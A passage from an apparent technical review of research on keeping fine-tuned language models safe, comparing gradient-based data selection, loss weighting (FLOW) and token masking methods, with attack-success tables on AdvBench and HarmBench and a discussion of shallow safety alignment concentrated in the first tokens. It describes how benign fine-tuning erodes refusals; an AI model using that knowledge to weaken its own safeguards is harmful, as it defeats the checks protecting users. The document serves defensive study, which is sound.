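The second step is meant to remove outliers and examples the model has memorized. It also saves computation, because the program doesn't need gradients for the dropped examples. The researchers estimate that about 68% of examples pass, which is the share of a normal distribution within one standard deviation of the mean.

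Suppose ten examples have losses of 0.2, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.5, 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 and 7.4. Their average is 2.0 and their standard deviation is 1.9, so the program keeps losses between about 0.1 and 3.9. Only the last example drops out. Its large loss widens the range enough to keep the easiest example in. If the other nine have gradient norms of 0.8, 1.5, 2.1, 2.8, 3.4, 3.9, 5.0, 6.2 and 9.0, the median is 3.4, and the program trains on the two examples with norms of 3.4 and 3.9.

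Unlike the first experiment, this method updates the measurements as the model changes and filters by loss before using gradients. The loss filter may matter more than the paper suggests. On Qwen3-4B, Bach and colleagues varied the share of each batch that the program keeps.

| Examples used | ASR | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| All (ordinary fine-tuning) | 16.6% | 54.2 |
| Random sample | 11.8% | 55.0 |
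| 60% closest to the median | 6.6% | 57.2 |
| 40% closest to the median | 5.5% | 57.1 |
| 20% closest to the median | 6.0% | 58.1 |
| 10% closest to the median | 2.7% | 59.3 |

If 68% of examples pass the loss filter and the program keeps 60%, the gradient step excludes only slightly more than one in ten of those that pass. The researchers write that larger shares approach the behavior of random sampling. Yet the ASR at 60% is 6.6%, close to the result at 20% and well below the 11.8% for random sampling. Dropping examples with extreme losses may therefore provide most of the benefit on this model. The paper doesn't include a run with the loss filter alone, which would show whether it does.

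The strictest setting had the lowest ASR and also the highest task score, though the text describes a small cost in task performance.

### Four tasks in sequence

Developers often fine-tune the same model several times. To imitate this, Bach and colleagues trained each model first on Dolly, then on grade-school math (GSM8K), medical exam questions (MedMCQA) and reading comprehension (SQuAD v2). They used LoRA at rank 32, made one pass over each dataset and repeated the sequence with three random seeds. They compared their method with ordinary fine-tuning, random sampling and three existing ways of limiting change:

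- KL regularization adds a penalty for KL divergence from the aligned model.
- Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalizes changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks. It identifies them with the Fisher information, which measures how much the outputs change when each parameter moves.
- O-LoRA trains the added matrices for each new task in directions at right angles to those it used for earlier tasks.

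The table gives the average ASR over the four stages, with the reported spread in parentheses. The last column is for HarmBench, a more varied benchmark that includes jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals).

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7 (13.6) | 44.2 (22.5) | 16.6 (7.7) | 27.8 (3.7) |
| Random sampling | 31.1 (14.3) | 31.9 (23.3) | 11.8 (5.8) | 17.2 (5.6) |
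| KL regularization | 33.5 (13.4) | 43.6 (21.6) | 17.8 (7.0) | 27.7 (1.0) |
| EWC | 17.4 (6.7) | 40.2 (11.8) | 14.1 (3.1) | 31.0 (6.7) |
| O-LoRA | 16.5 (19.7) | 23.3 (28.0) | 6.8 (6.5) | 10.0 (1.4) |
| Moderate gradients | 10.2 (7.1) | 18.3 (17.3) | 6.0 (5.4) | 5.0 (3.4) |

Moderate-gradient selection had the lowest average in every column. Some of its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning comes from training on less data. This accounts for about a fifth of the improvement on Qwen2.5 and nearly half on the other two models, assuming the random runs used the same share of the examples.

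The spreads are wide. On Llama, for example, the method's ASR was 18.3 ± 17.3. Bach and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the four stages rather than unstable training within a stage. If so, which is plausible, the spreads overstate the uncertainty about which method is better. But the paper doesn't give the ASR at each stage, so readers can't check whether the ranking holds at every stage. The method's lead over ordinary fine-tuning is large on all three models, but its lead over O-LoRA on AdvBench is too small to be convincing, particularly on Qwen3, where it is 0.8 points.

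The paper's criticism of EWC is too harsh. It says that EWC notably worsens safety on Llama, but the ASR it cites for EWC is 40.2%, slightly better than the 44.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. EWC did worse than ordinary fine-tuning only on HarmBench, by 3.2 points, which is less than the spread in EWC's results. On Qwen2.5, EWC cut the ASR by more than half.

Task order also made a large difference. When Llama learned medicine before math, the ASR was 1.0% with moderate-gradient selection, 1.2% with O-LoRA and 7.8% with random sampling. With reading comprehension second and math last, the figures were 0.8%, 4.0% and 15.5%. The methods kept the same ranking, but if these averages are comparable with those in the table, changing the order reduced the ASR under random sampling from 31.9% to 7.8%, a bigger change than most of the gaps between methods. When Alpaca replaced Dolly in a test on Qwen2.5,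 the ASR was 10.4% with moderate gradients, 19.0% with random sampling and 39.8% with ordinary fine-tuning.

None of the benchmarks measures refusals of harmless requests. This gap matters because the researchers put Dolly first partly to reduce such refusals, and a method that limits learning from Dolly might preserve some of them along with the useful ones.

Computing the extra gradients makes training take about 1.5 times as long. One pass over Dolly with Qwen2.5 took 21.6 minutes on a single H100 GPU, compared with 14.4 minutes for ordinary fine-tuning and 14.8 for O-LoRA. A developer who needs faster training could reasonably try O-LoRA first, although its task score on Qwen2.5 was about five points lower.

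### What the filtered models learned

Moderate-gradient selection roughly matched or exceeded ordinary fine-tuning on the average of the math, medical and reading tests, scoring 60.9 versus 59.1 on Qwen2.5, 46.4 versus 46.5 on Llama, and 58.1 versus 54.2 on Qwen3. KL regularization scored slightly higher than moderate-gradient selection on Qwen2.5, and O-LoRA scored slightly higher on Llama and Qwen3, although a table caption describes moderate-gradient selection as having the highest overall performance.

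These averages combine learning a new task with remembering old ones. The detailed results let us separate the two. The next table gives the change in accuracy on a subject, in percentage points, from just before to just after the model trained on it.

| Subject and model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Random sampling | Moderate gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-7B | +4.0 | +2.8 | +2.0 |
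| Medicine, Llama-3.1-8B | +1.1 | +1.3 | −0.8 |
| Medicine, Qwen3-4B | +3.9 | +3.1 | +0.4 |
| Reading, Qwen2.5-7B | +2.5 | +4.6 | +8.1 |
| Reading, Llama-3.1-8B | +14.2 | +16.7 | +13.9 |
| Reading, Qwen3-4B | +2.8 | +5.0 | +8.8 |

When trained on examples with moderate gradients, the models gained less from the medical data than they did with random sampling, and two of the three gained almost nothing or got worse. On reading comprehension, both Qwen models gained more, though these results varied a lot between seeds. The method's effect on performance therefore depends on the task, and a hospital that fine-tuned a model to improve its medical knowledge could lose most of the benefit even though the overall average looked good.

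The method's clearest benefit for task performance was that the model retained more of its earlier skills. Just after math training, Qwen3's math accuracy was 69.9% with the method and 76.6% with ordinary fine-tuning. By the end of the training sequence, accuracy had fallen to 61.8% with the method and to 40.4% with ordinary fine-tuning.

### Independent evidence

The closest independent test points in a different direction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, compared several ways of predicting which benign examples will weaken safety. One of them, which Guan and colleagues proposed in 2025, is based on gradient size:

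score = log(G² + 1) + log(number of answer tokens + 1)

where G is the gradient norm. The second term offsets the tendency of short answers to have large gradients. It means that the test is not an exact replication, but examples with large gradients still tend to score highly. For examples with the average gradient norms and answer lengths of Bach and colleagues' high, moderate and low groups, the formula gives about 8.2, 6.8 and 6.4.

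Wang and colleagues ranked the examples in Dolly and Alpaca by this score, formed five sets of 1,000 from the highest-scoring to the lowest, and fine-tuned a separate model on each set for ten passes. The table gives the resulting ASR on AdvBench, again measured with Llama Guard 3.

| Model and data | Highest scores | Second | Middle | Fourth | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 2.9% | 44.4% | 47.3% | 54.2% | 16.0% |
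| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 86.9% | 14.6% | 14.6% | 63.7% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, Dolly | 3.7% | 1.0% | 13.1% | 14.6% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, Alpaca | 2.7% | 2.7% | 13.3% | 18.9% | 43.3% |
| Llama-2-7B, Dolly | 3.9% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 4.2% | 0.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 7.7% | 0.6% | 6.0% | 12.9% | 8.1% |

The ASR falls from left to right in none of the six rows, though it should in all of them if larger gradients reliably caused more drift. The highest-scoring set produced the highest ASR in only one row. The first row is the hardest to reconcile with Bach and colleagues' results, because it uses the same model, data, benchmark and judge as half of their selection experiment. In that row, the highest-scoring examples left the model far safer than the middle ones did.

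On a second benchmark, CategoricalHarmfulQA, the highest-scoring set was more harmful than the lowest-scoring one in three of the six combinations. Again, none showed a steady decline.

These results also have weaknesses. Wang and colleagues included the score as a baseline for their own method, and they don't report the spread across repeated runs. The large jumps between neighboring sets suggest a good deal of noise. Training for ten passes over 1,000 examples also differs from three passes over 3,000, and it could teach a model a style of answering that affects the classifier's judgments. When they ranked Dolly by answer length alone, the set with the shortest answers, which tend to have high losses, produced the lowest ASR on Qwen3-8B, at 1.8%, perhaps because a model that has learned to reply in three tokens has little room to say anything harmful.

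Even with these reservations, the results make it hard to treat gradient size as a general predictor of drift. Bach and colleagues' evidence supports a narrower rule for developers fine-tuning a similar model on data like Dolly, which is that they should avoid selecting the examples with the largest gradients. Whichever examples they choose, they should test the model's refusals after training.

The more recent *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) also removes a fifth of the training examples to preserve safety, but it removes those whose gradients point in a similar direction to the gradients of unsafe responses. This tests a different property of the gradient, so it doesn't resolve the disagreement.

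## Weighting the easy examples instead

A developer who wants to limit drift can give hard examples less weight instead of deleting them. Sanyal and colleagues do this with FLOW (fine-tuning with pre-trained loss-oriented weighting), which they designed for developers who have a model but not its original training data. Related methods reweight individual tokens within an answer. Most of the evidence for these methods concerns retained skills, such as coding and general knowledge, rather than refusals.

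### How FLOW sets the weights

Before fine-tuning, the program computes the average loss per token, f_i(θ₀), of each example on the starting model. It then gives the example the weight

w_i = exp(−f_i(θ₀)/τ)

and trains on the weighted sum of the losses. The constant τ controls how quickly the weight falls as the loss rises. Sanyal and colleagues set it to the median loss, so an example with a loss of zero has a weight of 1, one with the median loss has 0.37, and one with twice the median loss has 0.14. The weights stay fixed during training, even if an example that started out hard becomes easy.

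The exponential comes from a compromise between favoring easy examples and using all the data. Let the weights π_i add up to 1, and choose them to minimize

Σ_i π_i f_i(θ₀) + τ Σ_i π_i ln π_i

The first term alone would put all the weight on the easiest example. The second term is the negative of the entropy, and it is smallest when all the weights are equal. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each weight satisfies

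f_i(θ₀) + τ(1 + ln π_i) + λ = 0

where λ is a constant that makes the weights add up to 1. Therefore ln π_i equals −f_i(θ₀)/τ plus a constant that is the same for every example, which gives FLOW's rule.

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO), a form of worst-case weighting, does the opposite. It solves

min_θ max_π [Σ_i π_i f_i(θ) − τ Σ_i π_i ln π_i]

The inner maximum gives each example a weight proportional to exp(+f_i(θ)/τ). These weights depend on the current model, so they change during training. Sanyal and colleagues expect DRO to encourage forgetting, but they did not include it in their experiments.

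The table uses three examples with losses of 1.67, 2.33 and 5.23, so τ is 2.33. We assign them the gradient norms from the earlier worked example (1.35, 3.89 and 16.77). The last three columns show each example's share of the summed gradient norms at the start of training.

| Loss | FLOW weight | DRO weight | Share, equal weights | Share, FLOW | Share, DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.67 | 0.49 | 2.05 | 6% | 17% | 2% |
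| 2.33 | 0.37 | 2.72 | 18% | 37% | 6% |
| 5.23 | 0.11 | 9.44 | 76% | 46% | 92% |

FLOW weights the hardest example about a fifth as much as the easiest, while DRO weights it 4.6 times as much. Under FLOW, the hardest example still contributes more than either of the others because its gradient is much larger. FLOW is therefore milder than the moderate-gradient selection Bach and colleagues tested, which would leave this example out.

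### A theorem for linear models

Sanyal and colleagues also analyze a case simple enough to solve exactly. The correct output for an input x is the inner product ⟨θ_old, x⟩ in the old task and ⟨θ_new, x⟩ in the new one. Fine-tuning starts at θ_old, which differs from θ_new by the vector e = θ_old − θ_new.

The starting model's squared error on a new example is ⟨e, x⟩², where x is the input and e is the direction in which the tasks disagree. An example is therefore hard only if its input has a large component along e. Giving hard examples less weight reduces how much the data vary along e, which slows learning in that direction.

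Suppose the new inputs vary equally and independently in every direction. Let

μ = √(τ / (τ + 2‖e‖²))

The weighted data then have a variance of μ³ along e and μ in every other direction. After K steps of gradient descent, with the learning rate raised to compensate for the common factor μ, the parameters are

θ_K = θ_new + (1 − μ²)^K e

Ordinary training at the corresponding learning rate reaches θ_new in one step. With τ at the median loss, μ² is about 0.19, so FLOW leaves 81% of the gap after one step, 36% after five and 13% after ten. The full theorem also allows a correlation of strength ρ between e and one other direction, which tilts the slowest direction slightly away from e.

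Stopping partway between θ_old and θ_new can give a lower combined error on the two tasks than stopping at either end. If the old inputs also vary equally in every direction, the combined error is ‖e‖² at both ends and half that at the midpoint. But FLOW also reaches θ_new if it runs for enough steps, and choosing the best place to stop requires some knowledge of the old task. In the uncorrelated case, ordinary training with a smaller learning rate moves along the same straight line. The theorem therefore explains how FLOW slows forgetting but does not show that it works better than lowering the learning rate.

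The analysis also makes strong assumptions. Both tasks are linear with no label errors, the new inputs follow a normal distribution whose correlations have a special form, and new data is unlimited. Sanyal and colleagues argue that the insight carries over to neural networks, citing work in which very wide networks behave like linear models during training. The analysis does not distinguish refusals from any other old behavior.

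### What FLOW kept and what it cost

In the language experiments, Sanyal and colleagues trained two small pretrained models on MetaMathQA, a set of 395,000 math problems with worked answers. GSM8K measures the new skill. The other columns show scores for commonsense reasoning, general knowledge (MMLU) and Python programming (MBPP). The distance penalty is an older method that penalizes the squared distance from the starting parameters.

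| Model and method | Commonsense | MMLU | MBPP | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, before | 57.2 | 49.6 | 28.4 | 24.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 55.1 | 45.6 | 16.8 | 63.4 |
| Distance penalty | 57.0 | 48.4 | 24.8 | 62.9 |
| FLOW | 57.6 | 49.3 | 26.8 | 62.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before | 54.5 | 54.3 | 38.0 | 26.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.7 | 45.3 | 17.8 | 67.0 |
| Distance penalty | 53.6 | 51.3 | 33.6 | 66.9 |
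| FLOW | 54.3 | 51.9 | 36.0 | 65.6 |

FLOW's math accuracy was 0.8 points lower than ordinary fine-tuning's on Gemma and 1.4 points lower on Llama, but its programming accuracy was 10 points higher on Gemma and 18 points higher on Llama. For most developers that would be a good trade.

Some of the benefit probably comes from the learning rate. The researchers chose each method's rate by its GSM8K score alone, and ordinary fine-tuning got twice FLOW's rate on both models. The distance penalty used the same rate as FLOW, so it is a fairer comparison. FLOW's lead in programming shrinks to 2.0 and 2.4 points against it, and each method was run only once. Adding FLOW to LoRA on Gemma raised MMLU from 44.3 to 47.7 and GSM8K from 60.4 to 61.5.

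FLOW reduced accuracy on new tasks more in the image experiments. The researchers fine-tuned ResNet-50, an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, on six smaller datasets in turn. On average, ordinary fine-tuning reduced ImageNet accuracy from 79.0% to 36.9%, while FLOW kept it at 76.1%. Average accuracy on the new datasets was 91.8% with ordinary fine-tuning and 86.3% with FLOW. The gap was larger on car models, where ordinary fine-tuning reached 89.9% and FLOW reached 74.6%. FLOW did better than ordinary fine-tuning on dog breeds, many of which ImageNet already includes, with 91.2% accuracy compared with 89.3%. The accuracy FLOW loses on a new task therefore seems to depend on how much the task differs from what the model has already learned.

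None of these experiments measured refusals, and the two language models were base versions that had not been trained to refuse, so the results can't show whether FLOW keeps an aligned model safe. It might, since Bach and colleagues found less safety drift after training on low-gradient examples. But the lowest-scoring examples in Wang and colleagues' tests were often not the safest.

A direct test would fine-tune an aligned model with weights based on that model's own losses, then measure its attack success rate and its refusals of harmless requests. One control would be ordinary training, tuned to reach the same score on the new task, to show whether FLOW does more than slow training down. A second would be FLOW with the same weights shuffled among the examples, to show whether giving hard examples less weight matters.

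### Masking unlikely tokens

An answer that is easy on average can still contain a few very unlikely tokens. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) remove those tokens from the loss and train on the rest. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a single token's perplexity is 1/p, where p is its probability. Their method, selective token masking (STM), masks tokens with a perplexity above 2.5 (a probability below 0.4), which make up about 20% to 24% of the tokens. The model still reads the masked tokens as context for later ones but doesn't learn to produce them.

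The idea came from the finding that models forgot less when they trained on their own correct answers than when they trained on the answers supplied with the dataset. For Llama 3 8B on the MBPP programming problems, the supplied answers had an average perplexity of 4.83, compared with 1.16 for the model's own answers. If lower perplexity explained the difference, masking should have a similar effect without the need to generate new answers, which took 17 hours of GPU time here.

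Wu and colleagues tested this by using LoRA to fine-tune models that already followed instructions. The table gives percentage changes from the original model's scores. "Other tasks" is an average over four benchmarks not used in training.

| Model and training data | Ordinary, other tasks | Ordinary, new task | STM, other tasks | STM, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, MBPP | −38.2 | −21.8 | +0.4 | 0.0 |
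| Gemma 2 2B, MATH | −36.7 | −22.8 | −2.9 | +7.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, MBPP | −34.7 | −2.2 | −0.2 | +3.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | −14.1 | −17.8 | −0.3 | +6.4 |

STM prevented nearly all the forgetting, but ordinary fine-tuning was a weak baseline because it made the models worse even at the task they were training on. Lowering ordinary fine-tuning's learning rate 200-fold cut Llama's performance drop on other tasks from 34.7% to 1.6%. STM's gains on the new task were also modest. The 3.2% increase on MBPP came from solving seven more problems out of 378, and Gemma did not improve.

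A control on Gemma separates the effect of masking in general from the effect of masking unlikely tokens. Masking a random quarter of the tokens reduced the loss on other tasks from 38.2% to 8.6%, about three-quarters of STM's improvement. Masking the most likely quarter worked about as well as the random mask. The choice of tokens mattered more for the new task, where performance dropped by 15.6% under the random mask but did not drop under STM.

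STM also changed the parameters much less than ordinary training did. On Llama, the norm of the change was 0.55 with STM and 17.75 with ordinary training. When the researchers used standard regularization methods to keep ordinary training to norms between 0.54 and 0.75, the models still lost 3.5% to 11.2% on other tasks, while training with STM caused no loss. This is the paper's best evidence that unlikely tokens do harm beyond making the update larger.

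Unlike Sanyal and colleagues, Wu and colleagues also checked refusals, though only after training on programming data. Gemma refused 98.5% of AdvBench's harmful requests before training, 98.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and 98.7% after STM. Wu and colleagues conclude that even severe forgetting of other skills left safety intact. However, the table with these figures lists a loss of only 1.7% on other tasks after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 38.2% in the main results, so the refusal test seems to come from a much gentler training run. The test doesn't establish that refusals survive when other skills collapse. It also can't show that STM protects refusals, because ordinary fine-tuning didn't reduce them.

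### Favoring tokens of middling confidence

*InfoSFT* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) gives unlikely tokens less weight without discarding them, and ignores tokens the model already predicts well. It assumes that a training answer is one of many a good writer might have given. Suppose an expert would write a certain token with probability p, and the model gives it probability q. Ordinary training pushes q toward 1, but matching the expert only requires moving q to p.

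To derive the rule, they consider an update that multiplies the token's odds, q/(1 − q), by e^u. The KL divergence from the expert's distribution to the model's then changes by

ln(q e^u + 1 − q) − p u

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero shows that the best update makes the new probability exactly p, which requires

u = logit(p) − logit(q), where logit(t) = ln[t/(1 − t)]

The expert's probability is unknown, so Sabbaghi and colleagues replace it with a constant p̄ of 0.93, close to the average confidence of their models in their own correct answers. Turning the update into a weight on the ordinary gradient adds a factor of q, which gives

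w(q) = q × max(0, logit(p̄) − logit(q))

The weight is zero for tokens with a probability above 0.93, largest at about 0.57, and close to zero again for very unlikely tokens. The proof that using a constant in place of p is nearly optimal applies only when q is at most p̄/e², or about 0.13. It therefore doesn't cover the mid-probability tokens that the rule weights most heavily.

They compared InfoSFT with ordinary fine-tuning and with dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), an earlier method that weights each token by q alone. After training on 100,000 math solutions, the models had the following accuracies on the MATH500 benchmark, averaged over three runs.

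| Model | Before | Ordinary | DFT | InfoSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.2 | 61.6 | 59.2 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.8 | 53.4 | 65.4 | 69.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 24.0 | 15.5 | 27.8 |

InfoSFT was better for all three models, so giving unlikely tokens less weight can help a model learn the new task and also remember old ones. On programming data, InfoSFT's results were close to DFT's.

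Forgetting was measured by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on chemistry questions and, separately, on using software tools, each with several learning rates and one or two passes over the data. Varying these settings is better than comparing single runs because it shows how much each method forgets at different levels of learning. On chemistry, InfoSFT reached higher accuracy than the other two methods while retaining more programming, math and instruction-following ability. On tool use, ordinary fine-tuning learned more but forgot more. The retained skills again did not include refusals.

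### When unlikely tokens carry the lesson

The shop's answer, "You have 45 days", shows how these rules can go wrong. The table gives each token's weight. For FLOW, each token counts as a separate example, and τ is the median of the four losses.

| Token | Probability | Ordinary | STM | DFT | InfoSFT | FLOW by token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You | 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 1.31 | 0.19 |
| have | 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
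| 45 | 0.02 | 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.000003 |
| days | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.85 |

A token's weight times 1 − p, the size of the output-layer gradient for the correct token, roughly measures how much that token contributes to the update. The token "45" accounts for 64% of the total under ordinary training, 19% under InfoSFT, 5% under DFT and essentially none under the other two. A chatbot trained with STM would get better at saying "You have" and "days" but would not learn the policy.

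Sanyal and colleagues saw this happen when they applied FLOW to tokens instead of whole answers. Gemma's GSM8K accuracy rose from 24.5% before training to 62.6% with one weight per answer, but was 23.7% with one weight per token. Two passes over 395,000 problems with token weights produced no measurable improvement in math. The token weights didn't preserve old skills better either. Programming accuracy was 22.0%, compared with 26.8% for FLOW with whole answers.

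The ordinary version of FLOW avoids extreme weights by averaging the loss over each answer. Whole answers differ only moderately in average loss, so their weights do too. When tokens are weighted separately, the model predicts most of them with near certainty, so the median token loss is very small and any token with a substantial loss gets a weight close to zero. Sanyal and colleagues found that most token weights were near either 0 or 1, and they suspect that the tokens weighted near 0 were the ones the model needed to learn the task.

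InfoSFT is less extreme but can fail in the same way. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on long solutions that begin with a special marker and a reasoning trace, a format the model almost never produced on its own. The table gives accuracy on two sets of competition problems.

| Training | AMC | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.7 | 16.3 |
| Ordinary, two passes | 52.4 | 20.0 |
| DFT | 38.1 | 8.8 |
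| InfoSFT | 47.5 | 13.8 |
| Ordinary for one pass, then InfoSFT for one | 50.9 | 20.8 |

Neither DFT nor InfoSFT taught the model the new format, because both gave the format's tokens too little weight. One pass of ordinary training made those tokens likely enough for InfoSFT to give them more weight. An ordinary pass followed by InfoSFT performed about as well as two ordinary passes, scoring slightly lower on AMC and slightly higher on AIME.

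STM's good results are consistent with this, because its models could already solve many of the test problems before training and so had less to learn than Gemma did on GSM8K. A developer mainly adjusting the style or consistency of existing skills can probably down-weight unlikely tokens. One teaching new facts or a new format should give those tokens full weight at first, or use a method that doesn't weight them by probability alone.

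### Scoring tokens for safety

A single model's probability can't show whether a token is unlikely because it is new or because it is harmful. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, compare two models instead. They train one copy of the aligned model on harmful answers and another on good examples of the new task. Each token's score is

loss under the task model − loss under the harmful model

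A high score means the token is more typical of harmful answers than of the task. The TOSS method drops the 10% of tokens with the highest scores and trains on the rest.

The test of TOSS used a mixture of 90,000 ordinary examples and 22,000 harmful ones. GPT-4o compared each model's responses to harmful requests with those of a model trained on all the data. It rated the TOSS version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct better 88% of the time, compared with 65% for a version trained with a random 10% of tokens removed. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the figures were 70% and 49%. TOSS also did better than full training on the new task. About a fifth of the data was openly harmful, so these results are better evidence about cleaning contaminated data than about drift from benign fine-tuning.

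Li and colleagues made two comparisons relevant to difficulty. When they scored tokens with the task model alone, performance on the task improved but safety did not. In another test, they masked the first five tokens of every answer, where fine-tuning had moved the model furthest toward harmful behavior. This made the model somewhat safer but worse at the task, because those tokens also contain useful information.

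*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) keeps every token in training but limits how far the model's predictions can move on the tokens that matter for safety. It identifies these tokens by comparing an aligned model with its base version. With up to 10% harmful data, the attack success rate on HarmBench was between 13.5% and 29.5%, while task accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary fine-tuning.

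## Why short answers look hard

An example can have a high loss simply because its answer is much shorter than the ones the model usually gives. Bach and colleagues found this pattern among the examples with the largest gradients. It complicates their safety results, because an apparent effect of difficulty may be an effect of format. Short answers also concentrate training on the first few tokens of a response, which largely determine whether a chatbot refuses.

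### What the high-gradient examples were

Bach and colleagues computed gradient norms for 10,000 Dolly examples on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and divided the examples into three groups.

| Group average | Low-gradient | Moderate-gradient | High-gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 1.35 | 3.89 | 16.77 |
| Loss per token | 1.67 | 2.33 | 5.23 |
| Answer length in tokens | 201.7 | 54.6 | 11.5 |

Classification tasks, such as sorting animals into mammals and birds, made up 28.6% of the high-gradient group, compared with 13% of Dolly as a whole. Questions about a supplied passage made up 15.2%, compared with 12%. Bach and colleagues describe the high-gradient examples as format mismatches, in which the model tends to write a long answer but the dataset's answer is a word or a phrase.

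They conclude that their filter removes unusual formats rather than unusual content. The averages only partly support this, because more than half of the high-gradient group came from other kinds of task, and a short answer can also contain a new fact or a mistake. With this filter, a developer who wants one-word labels would lose many of the examples that teach the model to give them.

### How a one-word answer gets a high loss

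Suppose a dataset pairs the question "Is a tomato a fruit or a vegetable?" with the answer "Fruit". A chatty model would normally start with something like "Botanically speaking", so it gives "Fruit" a probability of only 0.02, for a loss of 3.91. The dataset marks the end of the answer with an end token. The model would normally continue with an explanation, so it gives the end token a probability of only 0.05, for a loss of 3.00. The average loss over the two tokens is 3.45.

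If a 60-token answer has first and last tokens that are just as unexpected, and a loss of 0.5 on each of the other 58, its total loss is higher than the short answer's (35.9 instead of 6.9), but its average is only 0.60. Averaging also reduces each token's effect on the gradient in longer answers. The derivative for the first token's score is −0.98 in both cases, but it is divided by 2 in the short answer and by 60 in the long one, so the first token has thirty times as much influence in the short answer.

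Wang and colleagues found that answers of 4 to 9 tokens in Dolly had average losses between 2 and 12, while most longer answers had losses between 1 and 4. In the short answers, the first token and the end token had high losses, and the losses on the tokens between them looked normal. The first token is hard to predict because a response can begin in many ways. The end token is hard because the model has learned to expect longer answers.

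The ranking can reverse if the program adds up the losses instead of averaging them. Multiplying average loss by average length in Bach and colleagues' audit gives totals of roughly 340 for the low-gradient group, 130 for the moderate group and 60 for the high-gradient group. These are approximations, but they suggest that the "easy" examples have the highest total loss. The averaging method also affects how much each answer counts in training. In a batch of the two tomato answers, the short one gets half the weight if the program averages each answer first, but only 2/62 if it averages over all 62 tokens.

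Researchers who select data for efficiency have run into the same problem. *LESS* (2024), a method that looks for training examples whose gradients resemble those of a target task, selected much shorter answers when it used raw gradients, and the resulting models performed worse. The paper suggests a simple explanation. Suppose each token's gradient is a part s shared by the whole answer plus independent noise with an average squared length of σ². For an answer of T tokens, the expected squared norm of the average gradient is

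‖s‖² + σ²/T

The noise cancels out in long answers, so their gradients are smaller. *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation* (2025) found a negative correlation between gradient norm and answer length throughout two passes of fine-tuning, so the effect isn't limited to the start of training.

Length probably explains only part of the gap in gradient norms in the audit. The high-gradient answers were about 17 times shorter than the low-gradient ones, and their norms were 12 times larger. Under the formula above, averaging out noise would account for a factor of about 4 at most. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) reports that norms fall roughly in proportion to 1/log T, which would give a factor of about 2. Sorting examples by gradient norm exaggerates the gap, but much of the remainder presumably comes from how unexpected the short answers were.

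### Why refusals depend on the first tokens

Refusals tend to begin in the same few ways. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful requests, and 96.1% of its responses began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then made the base version of the model, which had no safety training, begin its responses with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. For the base version of Gemma-7B, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%.

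A pretrained model can continue a refusal once one has begun, so safety training can succeed by changing little more than the opening words. Qi and colleagues found signs of this, which they call shallow safety alignment. On harmful answers, the KL divergence between the aligned and base models was much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain it with the same arithmetic that makes hard examples attractive for efficient training. After the opening of a refusal, the base model already predicts the remaining tokens well, and well-predicted tokens produce small gradients. If the model gives each later token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its output probabilities at that position is smaller than

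C √(2ε)

where C limits how quickly the token scores change with the parameters. For ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.14C. Safety training therefore has most of its effect on the opening tokens because they are the hard ones.

The theorem applies at the start of safety training and assumes near-certain predictions. When Lyu and colleagues measured two Llama base models, the probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens but leveled off around 0.5. At that level, the theorem's limit is too loose to show that later gradients are small, so the measurements support the general idea better than the theorem.

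Later work suggests that developers can make alignment deeper. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares staged safety training with a standard method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Staged training suppressed unsafe tokens more strongly throughout the response, and average suppression at positions 20 to 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's scale. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that harmful content can still be detected from models' internal states deep into a response, most clearly when the researchers insert the marker that opens the assistant's turn. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes current models as shallowly aligned. Its method trains a model to assess a request before deciding how to respond, which moves most of the effect of safety training from the opening words to that assessment.

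### What happens in the first ten steps

Even benign data can disturb the opening tokens of a model's answers. Chat models learn to begin ordinary answers with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the answers in many task datasets have no such opening. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on SAMSum, a set of conversations to summarize, and on SQL Create Context, which asks for database queries. In both cases, the gradients were much larger at the first few tokens than later in the answer.

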